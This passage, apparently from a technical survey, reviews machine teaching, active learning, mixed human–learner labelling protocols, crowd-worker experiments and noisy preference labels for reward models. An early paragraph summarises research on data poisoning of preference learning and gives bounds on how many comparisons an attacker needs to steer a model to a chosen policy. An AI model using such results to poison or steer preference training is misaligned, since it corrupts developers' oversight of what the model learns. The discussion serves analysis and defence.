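For a second learner, the move from state 1 to state 2 might often fail. That learner's best policy may then be to take the smaller reward, and the demonstration that suited the first learner would teach it the wrong policy. Lopes and Melo prove that for any demonstration that leaves out at least one state, there are two learners who draw different policies from it. A short demonstration is therefore safe only if the teacher knows how the world works for that learner.

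For preference labels on language models, the closest theory comes from research on attacks. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many comparisons an attacker needs to steer a learner to a policy the attacker has chosen. Mathematically, this attacker is a teacher who knows the target. If the learner fits a reward model from scratch, λ‖ω‖² / 0.278 comparisons are enough, where ω is a set of reward weights that makes the chosen policy optimal. This is the same formula that Liu and Zhu give for logistic regression.

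Nika and colleagues also study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With DPO, the number of comparisons the teacher needs grows with the squared distance between the chosen policy's parameters and the model's parameters before preference training. If the learner already has other labels, the upper bounds for both methods rise with the number of those labels.

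These theoretical bounds assume that rewards are linear in known features, or that policies have a similarly simple form, and that the teacher can produce a pair of responses with any feature difference. A person can make a response shorter by a chosen amount, but can't write one that differs from another by specified amounts in 4,096 internal values.

### How people teach without instructions

In an experiment by Khan, Mutlu and Zhu, people taught a threshold on a line, which is essentially the same task as the brevity example. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) reports that none of them used the optimal strategy of showing one example just on each side of the threshold. Most started at the two ends of the line and worked inwards. In the brevity example, that means opening with c = 0 and c = 8, which gives the learner no information. Khan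 and colleagues defend this habit on the grounds that people may see items as differing in many ways at once, and clear cases then help to show which of those ways matters.

In the earlier study by Cakmak and Thomaz, 24 people taught a robot called Simon what counts as a "house". They built each example from two paper shapes, one above the other. A house had a pink triangle above a square of any colour, and both pieces could be any size. The robot kept a version space, and people could test the robot at any time.

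The optimal strategy for this task takes five examples. The teacher shows a house, then a second house that differs in all three irrelevant features, which proves those features are irrelevant. Then the teacher changes the three relevant features one at a time, labeling each result "not a house".

Only 6 of the 24 people taught the robot the exact concept, using 10.67 examples on average. The others stopped too early. By the end of 14 of the 24 sessions, including some that stopped too early, the robot classified every arrangement correctly. Almost everyone began with a house, but only two people changed all the irrelevant features at once, and only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as they could have been.

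An active learner would have done better from the same starting point. After one example of a house, 64 hypotheses remain. Changing one feature at a time and checking whether the result is still a house takes six more labels, so the learner always identifies the target with seven in total. But finding the first house by picking arrangements at random would take about 33 tries on average, because only 16 of the 552 possible arrangements are houses. People gave a house as their first example in 22 of 24 cases.

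### Whether instructions help

In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had 20 people teach a simulated version of the robot, first without instructions and then with them. Without instructions, 8 of the 20 conveyed the exact concept. Ten were then told to use as few examples and questions as possible, and two of them succeeded. The other ten heard the optimal strategy explained step by step, and three succeeded, one with the minimum of five examples. By this measure neither instruction helped, though the groups are too small to conclude much.

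The explained strategy did help people teach the robot to classify everything correctly. The nine who succeeded with it took an average of 3.1 steps, counting both examples and tests, compared with 7.3 for the seven who succeeded in the group without instructions. Each step took longer (18 seconds instead of 10), but the researchers estimated that the total time fell from 86 to 56 seconds. Most people handled the two positive examples well, but on the negative ones many kept changing the same feature to new values when they should have moved on to the next feature.

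The 2014 study repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Cakmak and Thomaz recruited 160 people online to teach a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, defined by two to eight features. Half received written steps for the optimal strategy. The interface highlighted the relevant features and labelled each example correctly, so people only had to choose the faces.

| Measure | No guidance (80 people) | Step-by-step guidance (80 people) |
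|---|---|---|
| Conveyed the exact concept | 17 | 41 |
| Did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 | 17 |
| Robot's accuracy after as many examples as an optimal teacher needs | 39% | 82% |

The robot answered only when every remaining hypothesis agreed, and the accuracy figures count "not sure" as a miss. The guided group also spent less time, but about half of its members failed to convey the concept even though the screen showed them how to teach it. Of the 80 guided people, 57 said they had no trouble with the steps, so many of them must have made mistakes without noticing. Everyone who reported trouble mentioned the negative examples, and some had lost track of which features they had already changed. Guided teaching was also further from optimal with 16 features than with 8.

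For many learners, nobody knows an optimal teaching strategy that a person could follow. Even for a computer, finding the smallest teaching set is intractable in general. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore tested a rule of thumb, which was to vary the positive examples widely and choose negative examples that are almost positive. In the face task, the rule helped less than the exact steps did. In a task with 50 animal photographs, a program learned to recognise polar bears faster from 20 people who had the rule than from 20 who didn't, but both groups ended up close to perfect. In a third task, drawing the letter alpha with a mouse, the group with the rule finished with higher accuracy.

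People and the program also compared the photographs differently. Several guided teachers chose a particular panda as a near miss. A panda looks like a polar bear to a person, but the program compared only colours, and by colour this panda was far from the boundary. The teachers had followed the rule correctly but applied it to the wrong features. Raters who write near misses for a reward model could easily make the same mistake, since they know even less about the features it uses.

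Cakmak and Thomaz note that people's examples were poor for these particular learners but might have been good for another person. For instance, changing one detail at a time helps a human student, who might not notice three changes at once. Good guidance for teachers depends on the learner, not the concept, so a developer would have to write it only once for each learner. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the learner could even provide this guidance by analogy. It doesn't have the person's k, but it can give the example of someone with a k of 5, who should show it comparisons at 4.9 and 5.1.

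### Training people to give better labels

In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tested whether practice improves the labels themselves. Twenty novices taught a robot arm to reach a point by scoring eight movements with a slider. This learner needs at least eight scores to work out its parameters. The researchers chose the movements, so the experiment did not test how well people pick examples.

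All the participants then did a series of practice exercises. Ten saw the ideal score next to their own, and the other ten did not. Afterwards everyone taught the first skill again. They also taught a second skill, reaching a line, which they had tried once before the exercises but had not practised.

On the practised skill, the guided group's scoring error fell by 83%, and the error in the robot's movements fell by 89% (p = 0.013). On the unpractised skill, the group's scoring error fell by 64%. The robot's movement error fell by 70%, which the paper's abstract presents as an improvement, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The unguided group did not improve significantly on any measure.

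The evidence for better scoring is also weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues report p-values below one in a hundred million, but the Wilcoxon test they used cannot give a p-value below about 0.002 when it compares ten people before and after. They presumably pooled the group's 80 individual scores and treated them as independent, although scores from the same person tend to be similar.

The exercises also required a reward function that the researchers already had. Parts of it were unintuitive. The direction of a movement made no difference to its score, and one large movement that landed exactly on the target received the lowest score because the function penalised large movements. Participants learned to reproduce it. That is useful when an organisation has written down what it wants and needs people to apply it consistently, but when the aim is to find out what the raters themselves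 prefer, there is no ideal score to compare theirs with.

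## Letting both sides choose

When people choose all the examples, they often stop before the learner has the ones it needs. When the learner chooses them all, it may have to search without guidance for its first example of something rare. A mixed protocol tries to avoid both problems by having the person contribute examples while they have useful ones to offer, and having the learner request labels for cases it is still uncertain about.

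### The person first, then the learner

In the person-first mechanism that Suh and colleagues analyse, the person first gives at most TD examples, where TD is the teaching dimension. The learner then selects items to be labelled until every remaining hypothesis is within ε of the target. Suh and colleagues assume that all labels are correct, so teachers differ only in the items they choose.

An *optimal teacher* supplies a smallest teaching set, such as the two comparisons just on either side of k in the brevity example. The learner then has nothing left to ask, so the total is TD.

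A *seed teacher* cannot build such a set but can supply at least one item from each separate region of acceptable items. If a person accepts only responses within a certain band of lengths, one response of an acceptable length is enough. The learner can then skip the blind search and look for the two ends of the band. If active learning on its own needs AL labels and uses B of them for blind search, the total is at most TD + AL − B. The bound includes TD because the person may use the rest of their allowance on items that don't help the learner.

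All other teachers are *naive*. At worst, a naive teacher labels TD uninformative items, such as the comparisons at c = 0 and c = 8. The learner must then ask all AL questions itself, for a total of TD + AL labels. Since TD is never larger than AL, the total is at most twice AL. In the brevity example, where bisection takes six questions, the worst case is eight labels.

A person who teaches alone has no such limit. Suppose they label c = 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, choosing the brief response each time. Every label is correct, but after a thousand of them k could still be anywhere from 1 to 8. Someone who stops because they wrongly believe they have finished never reaches the required accuracy.

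| Worst case | Optimal teacher | Seed teacher | Naive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | TD | TD + AL − B | TD + AL |
| Learner alone | AL | AL | AL |
| Person alone | TD | no limit | no limit |

The table in Suh and colleagues' paper doesn't support their abstract's claim that mixed training beats both other protocols "across all human teaching abilities". With a naive teacher, the mixed protocol can take TD more labels than active learning alone, and an optimal teacher needs TD labels with or without the learner's questions. A threshold task has no blind search to skip, so the worst case for a seed teacher is no better than for a naive one. The mixed protocol does guarantee a limit on the extra labels needed because of a bad teacher, which teaching alone cannot.

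### What crowd workers did

Suh and colleagues tested the protocols on 481 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker taught a robot assistant which car prices to accept. In the threshold task, prices ran from $10,000 to $30,000 and the worker would pay up to $19,000. Two examples are enough to teach this (accept $19,000, reject $19,001), while binary search takes 14 questions. In the interval task, prices ran from $500 to $1,500 and the worker would accept $1,260 to $1,360. Four examples are enough to teach this, while the active learner needs 26 questions, 14 to find an acceptable price and 12 to find the ends of the range.

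The researchers told workers the target, described the kind of rule the robot was looking for, and asked for as few examples as possible. They excluded the 59 workers who mislabelled anything, because the theory assumes correct labels. The exclusions were uneven. Suh and colleagues report in their conference slides that 19 of the 39 workers who answered the active learner's questions in the interval task made an error. Across the experiment, workers mislabelled 4% of the examples the algorithm asked about and 2.2% of those they entered themselves.

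The results for workers who had no training in how to teach were as follows.

| | Threshold task | Interval task |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning: labels per worker | 14 | 26 |
| Mixed: mean labels per worker | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Mixed: used only a smallest teaching set | 19 of 38 | 12 of 31 |
| Teaching alone: used only a smallest teaching set | 12 of 38 | 12 of 37 |
| Teaching alone: gave more labels than necessary | 11 of 38 | 3 of 37 |
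| Teaching alone: stopped too early | 15 of 38 (39.5%) | 22 of 37 (59.5%) |

In the mixed condition, few workers gave close to the mean number of labels. On the threshold task, half the workers finished with two labels, and the other half averaged about 11. On the interval task, 12 workers finished with four labels, and the rest averaged about 19. Nobody exceeded the theoretical maximum of 16 labels on the threshold task or 30 on the interval task.

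The mixed condition had more optimal teachers, but its workers did not choose better examples. Among workers who taught alone, 20 of 38 on the threshold task and 15 of 37 on the interval task began with a smallest possible teaching set, about the same shares as in the mixed condition. Eight of the 20 and three of the 15 then gave more examples than necessary. In the mixed condition, the cap on examples stops such workers once they have given a smallest set.

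Some workers misunderstood the learner. Several thought the robot needed a typical example from the middle of the range as well as the boundaries. Others gave the lowest and highest acceptable prices in the threshold task, as if they were teaching an interval. One worker in a pilot gave the robot the four examples it needed and then all the remaining acceptable prices.

Every seed teacher in the mixed interval condition needed fewer than 26 labels, as the theory predicts. But a seed saves fewer than the 14 labels used in blind search, because blind search also narrows the range. By the time it finds an acceptable price, it has rejected $1,250 and $1,375, so each end needs only six more questions. A worker who supplies $1,300 and three useless examples leaves the learner up to 18 questions, ten for the lower end and eight for the upper. With the worker's four examples, that makes 22 labels,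 compared with the 16 that would be needed if the seed saved all 14.

### Teaching the teachers

Suh and colleagues also tested guidance by analogy, giving some workers hints such as the two examples that would teach a threshold of $20,000. On the interval task, another group completed a tutorial with three short quizzes that showed how each example narrows the robot's options.

The hints and the tutorial both raised the share of optimal teachers, but the tutorial raised it more. Some workers copied the pattern in the hints, and many who gave the right examples also added others that the robot did not need. Workers who had taken the tutorial could sometimes explain why the four examples were enough. The tutorial takes time, so it makes more sense for people who will teach the same learner repeatedly.

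### Labels saved and time saved

In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the average mixed-initiative worker needed about half as many labels as active learning. Counted in labels, this supports the main message of their slides, "Do not run active learning. We have a better procedure." But choosing an example took workers about six times as long as answering. They gave 17.3 labels a minute when the computer chose the price and 2.8 a minute when they chose it themselves, which is about 3.5 seconds per answer and 21 seconds per chosen example.

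The table below converts the label counts at that rate. The row for the average mixed worker is calculated by assuming that everyone used their full allowance of two or four examples.

| Time, measured in answers | Threshold task | Interval task |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 14 | 26 |
| Mixed, optimal teacher | 12 | 25 |
| Mixed, average worker | 17 | 34 |
| Mixed, worst case | 26 | 51 |

Even a perfect teacher saves almost no time, and the average worker takes longer than with active learning alone. If teachers who aren't optimal contribute nothing, the mixed protocol needs fewer labels than active learning on either task once about 15% of teachers are optimal. To take less time, it needs 88% to be optimal on the threshold task and 95% on the interval task. The actual shares were 50% and 39%.

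These conversions are rough. Active learning on the interval task should take 90 seconds at 17.3 labels a minute, but the paper reports an average of 63 seconds for workers who answered the computer's questions and 56.5 for those who taught alone. The averages probably come from different mixes of people or tasks. The time per chosen example also includes working out what to do, which would take less time for a worker who teaches a hundred targets. However, typing a price is about the easiest way to create an example. Writing two responses to a prompt takes much longer, although comparing two long responses also takes longer than judging a price.

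A separate study, *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2018), suggests a similar ratio. The researchers paid crowd workers three cents to label an item and 15 cents to find or write an example of a rare class. They set these prices after preliminary trials so that both jobs paid about the same per hour, which implies that finding or writing an example takes about five times as long as labeling an item.

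Because giving an example takes about as long as answering five or six questions, the mixed protocol clearly saves time only when an example replaces a long search. If the acceptable prices in the interval task covered ten dollars instead of a hundred, the learner could need up to 127 questions to find the first one. A worker could instead name an acceptable price in the time it takes to answer about six questions, though the learner would then need a dozen or so extra questions to find the two ends.

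### What the reviewers objected to

The International Conference on Machine Learning published both the paper by Suh and colleagues and three reviews of it. One reviewer recommended acceptance because the paper was the first formal analysis of a practical topic. Another found no new results and thought the paper could not be accepted. The third called the general results "fairly obvious" but found the experiment fascinating, and regretted that it covered only very simple concepts.

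I think the objection about simple concepts matters more than the one about novelty, because an obvious argument can still be correct and useful. Thresholds and intervals on a line are unusually easy to teach, since anyone can see what lies just inside and just outside the boundary. The reviewer who found the experiment fascinating pointed out that people teaching a classifier of text or images would have no intuitive grasp of the features it uses, and that the hints would stop working because nobody could describe another target for teachers to imitate. The same applies to a reward model. A developer could show a rater the ideal comparisons for some other set of 4,096 weights, but the rater would learn nothing from them.

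The mechanism also requires knowing TD in advance, because TD caps the number of examples the person can give. For a threshold or an interval, TD is nearly always two or four. For other targets it varies widely and depends on the target itself, which the learner doesn't know. In the response-length example, TD is four for a person with one acceptable band but 99 for a person who accepts nothing. If the learner sets the cap at 99 to cover both, a naive teacher can waste 99 labels.

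A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a cap without reference to TD. With a cap of m examples, the worst case is m + AL for the same reason as before, so the guarantee of at most twice AL still holds if m is no larger than AL. An optimal teacher who needs more than m examples gets cut off, but the learner continues from the examples already supplied. The stopping rule is harder to replace. A learner with a version space can tell when every remaining hypothesis is close enough to the target, but a neural reward model has no comparable test.

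### When the learner should ask

The person-first mechanism hands over control once. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, compared other arrangements using Simon, the robot that learned about houses made of paper shapes. Each of 24 people taught it four concepts of similar complexity, one in each of four modes:

- The robot never asked questions.
- The robot asked for a particular example after every label.
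- The robot asked only after an uninformative example, or when fewer than a fifth of the possible arrangements could still teach it anything.
- The robot asked only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?"

People taught more accurately in all three modes with questions than in the mode without them, where most failed to convey the exact concept. The researchers found no significant difference in learning among those three modes. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone started with the mode that had no questions. Each mode also used a different concept, which could have affected the results.

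The modes differed more in how people experienced them. When the robot asked constantly, some people felt bombarded and others liked not having to think. Participants rated control as about equally shared with the robot in that mode, and said they had more of it in the others. Two thirds preferred inviting the robot's questions to letting it decide when to ask.

Questions did not save time. When the robot asked them, people underestimated how much it had learned and kept teaching after it had finished. Without questions, people overestimated its progress, which explains why so many stopped early. Cakmak and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a better way to show when it has learned the concept. In Suh and colleagues' mechanism, the learner decides when to stop, so people's misjudgements can't prolong the task.

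People also declined some of the robot's requests. Simon could ask for only one of the two shapes to change at a time, so it sometimes had to request an arrangement whose label it could already predict, as a step towards a useful one. When Simon decided when to ask, most of the requests people declined were for these predictable arrangements. The label counts in the theory are based on the assumption that the person answers every request, but people may stop cooperating with a learner that asks pointless questions.

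### Giving each side the part it does well

In a follow-up, *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) divided the work according to what each side knows. People teaching "house" with the five-example strategy had usually managed the first two examples, both houses, but lost track during the three negative ones.

An active learner is good at finding the three negative examples but bad at finding the second house. If it changes three features at once and the answer is "not a house", it cannot tell which changes mattered, so it is safer to change one feature at a time. The teacher knows which features are irrelevant and can change them all in one example, which reduces the hypotheses from 64 to eight. The learner can then identify the correct one with three questions, bringing the total to five, the same as for an optimal teacher working alone.

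Ten people followed this division of labour with a simulated robot, supplying two houses and then pressing a button to get its questions. All ten taught the robot the exact concept with the fewest possible examples, or close to it. Ten others could ask for questions whenever they liked but had no instructions on how to start, and their examples were less informative on average.

This seems to me a better design than asking the person for a complete teaching set, though the groups are small and the concept is simple. The person gives two examples where the learner would otherwise be slow, and the learner does the tedious checking. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that the design depends on the learner's questions coinciding with the second half of the optimal teaching sequence, as they do for this kind of concept. They leave open whether this is true of other kinds.

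They also calculate that, with six features that each have two possible values, a learner starting with no examples needs between 10 and 64 questions to identify any rule of this kind. Starting with one positive example as a seed reduces that to six.

### Sending people to search for rare examples

The advertising industry has used seeds at scale. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) describes a company that rated web pages so that advertisers could avoid pornography, hate speech and similar content. Depending on the category, between one page in ten thousand and one in ten million was objectionable. At those rates, an active learner may never find an objectionable page. Even when such pages are less rare, it tends to repeat its mistakes, because it selects pages for labeling using a model trained on no examples from large parts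 of the rare class.

As an alternative, Attenberg and Provost propose paying people to look for pages of each kind with a search engine, which they call guided learning. They compared it with active learning on six collections of text in which the rare class made up from about one in 20 items to one in 200. Accuracy improved much faster per example with guided learning. When searching cost so much more than labelling that neither method was clearly better, a mixture of the two could beat either alone, and the company itself used a mixture.

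In these experiments, the researchers simulated a searcher by drawing examples at random from pages whose labels they already had, half from each class. Random drawing turns up unusual cases as readily as obvious ones, whereas a real person with a search engine finds the pages it ranks highly, which are likely to be typical and easy to recognise. The results therefore probably overstate how well guided learning works.

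Lin and colleagues worked out when searching for rare examples is cheaper than labelling items at random. Labelling an item costs three cents, and paying a person to find a rare example costs 15 cents. If a share p of the items belongs to the rare class, random labelling costs 3/p cents per rare example, so the two methods cost the same when p is 20%. At 2%, searching yields ten times as many rare examples per dollar.

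Nobody knows p in advance, and active learning gets better at finding rare items as the model improves. Lin and colleagues therefore let an algorithm switch between methods. It estimates each method's cost per rare example so far and subtracts a bonus that is larger for methods it has seldom tried. It uses the method with the lowest result for the next 50 items, then updates the estimate. In tests on news headlines, the algorithm beat an earlier hybrid method by up to 14.3 points on a measure of accuracy averaged over the budget.

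They also paid workers ten cents to change a positive example just enough to make it negative. In this experiment, such near misses were never the best use of the money, whatever the share of the rare class, although they are recommended in teaching theory because they show where the boundary is. When rare examples made up only 1% of the data, it was better to take random items, assume they were negative, and spend the whole budget on finding positive ones. Buying near misses made the training set 40% smaller.

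### Asking for what the learner has missed

A person who searches for hate speech will find plenty, but all of it may be of a kind the filter already catches. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer and colleagues let the learner direct the search. Besides the usual request for a label, called LABEL, the learner can make a SEARCH request. It submits its current version space, and the person returns a labelled example that every hypothesis in that space gets wrong, or reports that there is none.

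Requiring a mistake that every hypothesis makes excludes uninformative corrections. A person looking for mistakes by a single fitted model may return a case just over its boundary, and correcting it barely changes anything. A mistake shared by all the hypotheses shows that the learner is considering the wrong kind of rule. For reward models, the nearest equivalent would be a pair that every member of an ensemble ranks incorrectly.

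The learner starts with a very simple class of rules and moves to a larger one only after finding a counterexample. Suppose the person who accepts only certain response lengths has two separate bands of acceptable lengths. The simplest hypothesis rejects everything. The first SEARCH returns an acceptable length, which refutes that hypothesis, so the learner moves on to rules with one band and uses LABEL to find the band's ends. The next SEARCH returns either a length in the other band or a rejected length between the two, and the learner moves on to rules with two bands. For k bands, the learner makes at most k + log₂(1/ε) SEARCH requests, and the number of labels grows polynomially in k and log(1/ε). With labels alone, even a single band can require on the order of 1/ε labels.

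SEARCH can also replace any ordinary question without losing information. In the brevity example, instead of asking about c = 4, the learner can ask for a comparison where every k above 4 predicts the wrong choice. A person whose k is 3.1 might return the comparison at c = 3.5 and choose the accurate response. This shows that k is below 3.5, while the ordinary question would have shown only that it is below 4.

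These counts leave out a lot of the work needed to answer "there is none". To give that answer reliably, the person has to know that no counterexample exists. An hour of unsuccessful searching shows only that counterexamples are hard to find. Showing that a rare kind of failure is absent takes about 1/ε labels when only labels are used, but SEARCH counts the same conclusion as a single request. SEARCH is therefore much more useful for finding failures than for showing that none remain.

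Beygelzimer and colleagues account for a search taking more effort than a label. If one search takes as much effort as τ labels, another version of their algorithm normally collects τ labels between searches, so that about half the effort goes to each. They prove that the total effort needed to reach a given accuracy is at most about twice the effort of the labels and searches required. With the timings from the car-price experiment, τ would be about six.

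### Answering a question and adding an example

A person can also add an example of their choice to each answer. *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) studies a protocol in which the learner asks about an item and the teacher gives its label along with a second labelled item. The second item must relate to the first in a way a learner could interpret, such as being similar with the opposite label or very different with the same label. For preference labels, a rater could choose between two responses and then edit the rejected one until they prefer it to the other.

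If the teacher is optimal and can add any item, the total number of labels is between TD and twice TD. The upper limit holds because the teacher can ignore the learner's questions and supply one item from the smallest teaching set in each round, which takes at most TD rounds of two labels each. In the brevity example, the learner asks about c = 4 and the person chooses the accurate response, then adds c = 3.05 and chooses the brief one. The learner asks about the new midpoint, 3.525, and the person chooses the accurate response, then adds c = 3.15 and chooses the accurate response again. These four labels narrow k to an interval of 0.1. Bisection alone would need seven labels to do the same.

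Finding the best sequence of additions is harder than finding a smallest teaching set, because each addition changes the learner's next query. Wang and colleagues therefore analyse a greedy teacher, who each time adds the item that rules out the most hypotheses. They construct a case where this teacher needs on the order of √|H| times as many examples as an optimal one, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With 10,000 hypotheses, that is about 100 times as many. They also show that a learner close to bisection can finish sooner on its own than with a greedy teacher's help.

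In simulations on two sets of insect images, the greedy teacher saved labels when it could add any image. When it could choose only from the 1% of images most similar to the one the learner had asked about, or the 1% least similar, the learner usually did better without the teacher. The added images mostly repeated what the answer had already shown, and each one counted as a label. A rater who changes only a word or two of a response may cause the same problem, since the edited pair can be too close to the original for the learner to gain much from the second label.

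## What noisy answers do to each protocol

The label counts so far assume correct answers, but real raters make mistakes. Crowd workers in the car-price experiment got 2.2% to 4% of their labels wrong. The number of extra labels a learner needs to compensate depends on why raters make mistakes.

### Four reasons for a wrong label

A *slip* is a misclick or a misreading, equally likely on any comparison. Repetition corrects most slips with few extra answers. If a rater slips 5% of the time, all six answers in the brevity example's bisection are right only 74% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate per question to 0.7%. The bisection then succeeds 96% of the time with 18 answers, far fewer than the 127 that random comparisons need.

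*Near-indifference* causes the errors that the Bradley–Terry model allows for, which are most likely when the two options have similar rewards. Repeating the question still works, but the number of repeats needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the rewards. For a 95% chance that the majority is right, a learner needs about ten answers when the gap is one unit and about 1,080 when it is a tenth of a unit.

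*Systematic bias* pushes answers in one direction. Suppose a rater whose k is 4 overrates the accuracy of longer responses by half a point. Their answers fit a k of 3.5, and more answers only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong value.

*Disagreement* arises when raters want different things. Suppose half of them have a k of 2 and half a k of 6. A learner that fits one k to all their answers gets 4, which is wrong for every rater, and collecting more labels doesn't fix this.

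An active learner can easily mistake disagreement between raters for indifference. It concentrates its questions near c = 4, where the two groups together split evenly, just as raters with a k of 4 would. Random questions would reveal the discrepancy at values such as c = 2, where the mixed group picks the brief response 74% of the time but a k of 4 predicts 88%. Asking the same rater twice also helps distinguish disagreement from indifference. At c = 4, a rater from either group repeats their own answer 79% of the time, while two raters drawn at random agree half the time.

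Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, report that annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons in three well-known language-model projects. Those figures are not enough to identify the cause, because raters with identical rewards would disagree just as often if the two responses in every pair differed in reward by between 1.1 and 1.9 units.

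Error rates also depend on how much a protocol asks of people at once. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (2023), Tegen, Davidsson and Persson gave 18 volunteers four seconds to label each screen of one, three, six or nine photographs of cats and dogs. When the volunteers saw every photograph and decided for themselves what to correct, the resulting classifier got steadily worse as the number of photographs per screen increased. When an active learner showed them only the photographs it was unsure about, on average 62% of the total, the classifier's accuracy held fairly steady. The two protocols performed about equally well with one or three photographs per screen.

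The screen also showed the classifier's predicted label for each photograph, and if a volunteer left it unchanged, it counted as their own. Volunteers who ran out of time therefore confirmed the remaining predictions by default, so the resulting errors were systematically biased toward the classifier's predictions rather than random.

### The brevity example with noisy answers

Now suppose that k is 4, in the middle of the range, and that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, picking the brief response with probability σ(4 − c). Plain bisection does badly because its first question, at c = 4, is a coin flip, and its later questions close in on the region where answers are least reliable. After six questions, it ends up in one of the two intervals next to k only 12% of the time.

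The learner has to average many answers instead. The Fisher information measures how much one answer tells it about k on average. For a two-way answer with probability p, the formula is

(dp/dk)² / (p(1 − p)).

The derivative of σ(k − c) with respect to k is p(1 − p), so the information in one answer is also p(1 − p). It peaks at 1/4 when c = k. The standard error of the estimate after many answers is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. If every question is at c = k, a standard error of 1/16 requires

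1 / √(n/4) = 1/16, so n = 1,024.

If c is random between 0 and 8, the average information per answer is

(σ(4) − σ(−4)) / 8 = 0.1205,

and n is 256 / 0.1205, or about 2,100. With error-free answers, bisection needed 6 labels and random selection 127, about twenty times as many. With noisy answers, the active learner's advantage is only about twofold. (A standard error of 1/16 is also a weaker guarantee than an interval of width 1/8 that certainly contains k. The estimate falls within 1/16 of k about two thirds of the time, and raising that to 95% takes nearly four times as many answers.)

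k is unknown at the start, but this makes an active learner only slightly less efficient. A question half a point from k gives 94% of the maximum information, and a question one point away gives 79%. About fifty answers near k bring the standard error below 0.3, and after that the learner can place its questions almost perfectly.

The advantage of choosing the questions grows as the noise falls. Researchers describe a rater's reliability with a number β that multiplies the difference in reward. The chance p of picking the brief response becomes σ(β(k − c)). At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β rises they approach the error-free case. The information in an answer becomes β²p(1 − p), and selecting questions at random takes 2β / tanh(2β) times as many labels as asking them at the point of indifference.

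| Reliability β | Labels, all at c = k | Labels, c random | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,096 | 5,400 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 1,024 | 2,100 | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 256 | 1,025 | 4 times |
| 5 | 41 | 410 | 10 times |
| 10 | 10 | 205 | 20 times |

The last row is rough because the approximation needs a fair number of answers. The pattern arises because only questions within a few multiples of 1/β of the true k give the learner much information. That region covers much of the line when the rater is unreliable, so random questions often land in it, but it narrows as the rater becomes more reliable, until most random questions fall outside it.

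### Spending labels where the order is still in doubt

Zhao and Jun study the same problem with many unknown weights, where the goal is to order every pair in the pool correctly. As before, x is the difference between the two responses' features. Let the margin m be the size of the difference between their true rewards. The learner orders a pair correctly if its estimate of the reward difference has the right sign, so a larger margin leaves room for a larger error in the estimate.

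If the learner knew the true weights, it could work out the best share of labels for each pair in advance. The best shares are those that minimise the largest value in the pool of

xᵀH⁻¹x / m²,

where H is the average Fisher information per label. The numerator is proportional to the variance of the estimated difference. G-optimal design uses a similar numerator but does not divide by m², so it aims for equal precision on every pair, including pairs whose order is already clear. The minimum value, called ρ*, measures how hard the pool is.

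The learner doesn't know the true weights, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm approaches the ideal allocation in rounds. A warm-up batch gives a first estimate. In each round, the algorithm uses the latest estimate to choose an allocation and collects enough labels to bring the error on the undecided pairs below a target. It then sets aside the pairs whose estimated difference exceeds the target, halves the target, and repeats until every pair is decided. The number of labels is roughly proportional to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors and the labels used in the warm-up.

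They also prove that no method that is reliable for every possible set of weights can do much better. The gap between this lower bound and the main term of the algorithm's count depends on how lopsided the clearest pair is. If the rewards in that pair differ by four units, the gap is a factor of about seven, ignoring logarithmic factors and fixed constants.

The guarantee relies on a confidence bound that holds only when the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier answers. The algorithm therefore asks all the questions from its main rounds again at the end and fits the final reward model to the new answers alone. The warm-up also requires the developer to know in advance how predictable the most predictable answer in the pool can be.

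Zhao and Jun therefore offer a simpler, greedy rule with neither requirement. For each pair, it subtracts the size of the estimated difference from that estimate's confidence width, then picks the pair with the largest result. This result is how much the confidence interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. Consider responses A, B and C from the earlier example, with estimated rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. The difference between A and B is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.28, and the difference between B and C is 1.3 with a standard deviation of 1.02. If the confidence width is two standard deviations, the rule picks B and C, since 2.04 − 1.3 is more than 0.57 − 0.2. If it is one standard deviation, the order of B and C counts as settled and the rule picks A and B.

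In the clearest example, each of d pairs depends on a separate feature. The margin is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small margin ε. The number of labels a pair needs grows with the inverse square of its margin. A learner that always picks the pair with the widest confidence interval spreads its labels almost evenly across pairs, so every pair gets as many as the near-tie needs and the total grows as d/ε². The greedy rule stops collecting labels for a pair once its order is clear, so its total grows as d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

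The savings are smaller on real data. Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on a public Anthropic dataset of people's choices between assistant responses, using a linear reward on the frozen features of a small language model. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out choices than five alternatives, including random selection, uncertainty sampling and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, and uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up.

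They also had each reward model choose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, rather than people, evaluated the choices. The greedy rule did better than every alternative under both, though some confidence intervals included zero and the gain over D-optimal design was small.

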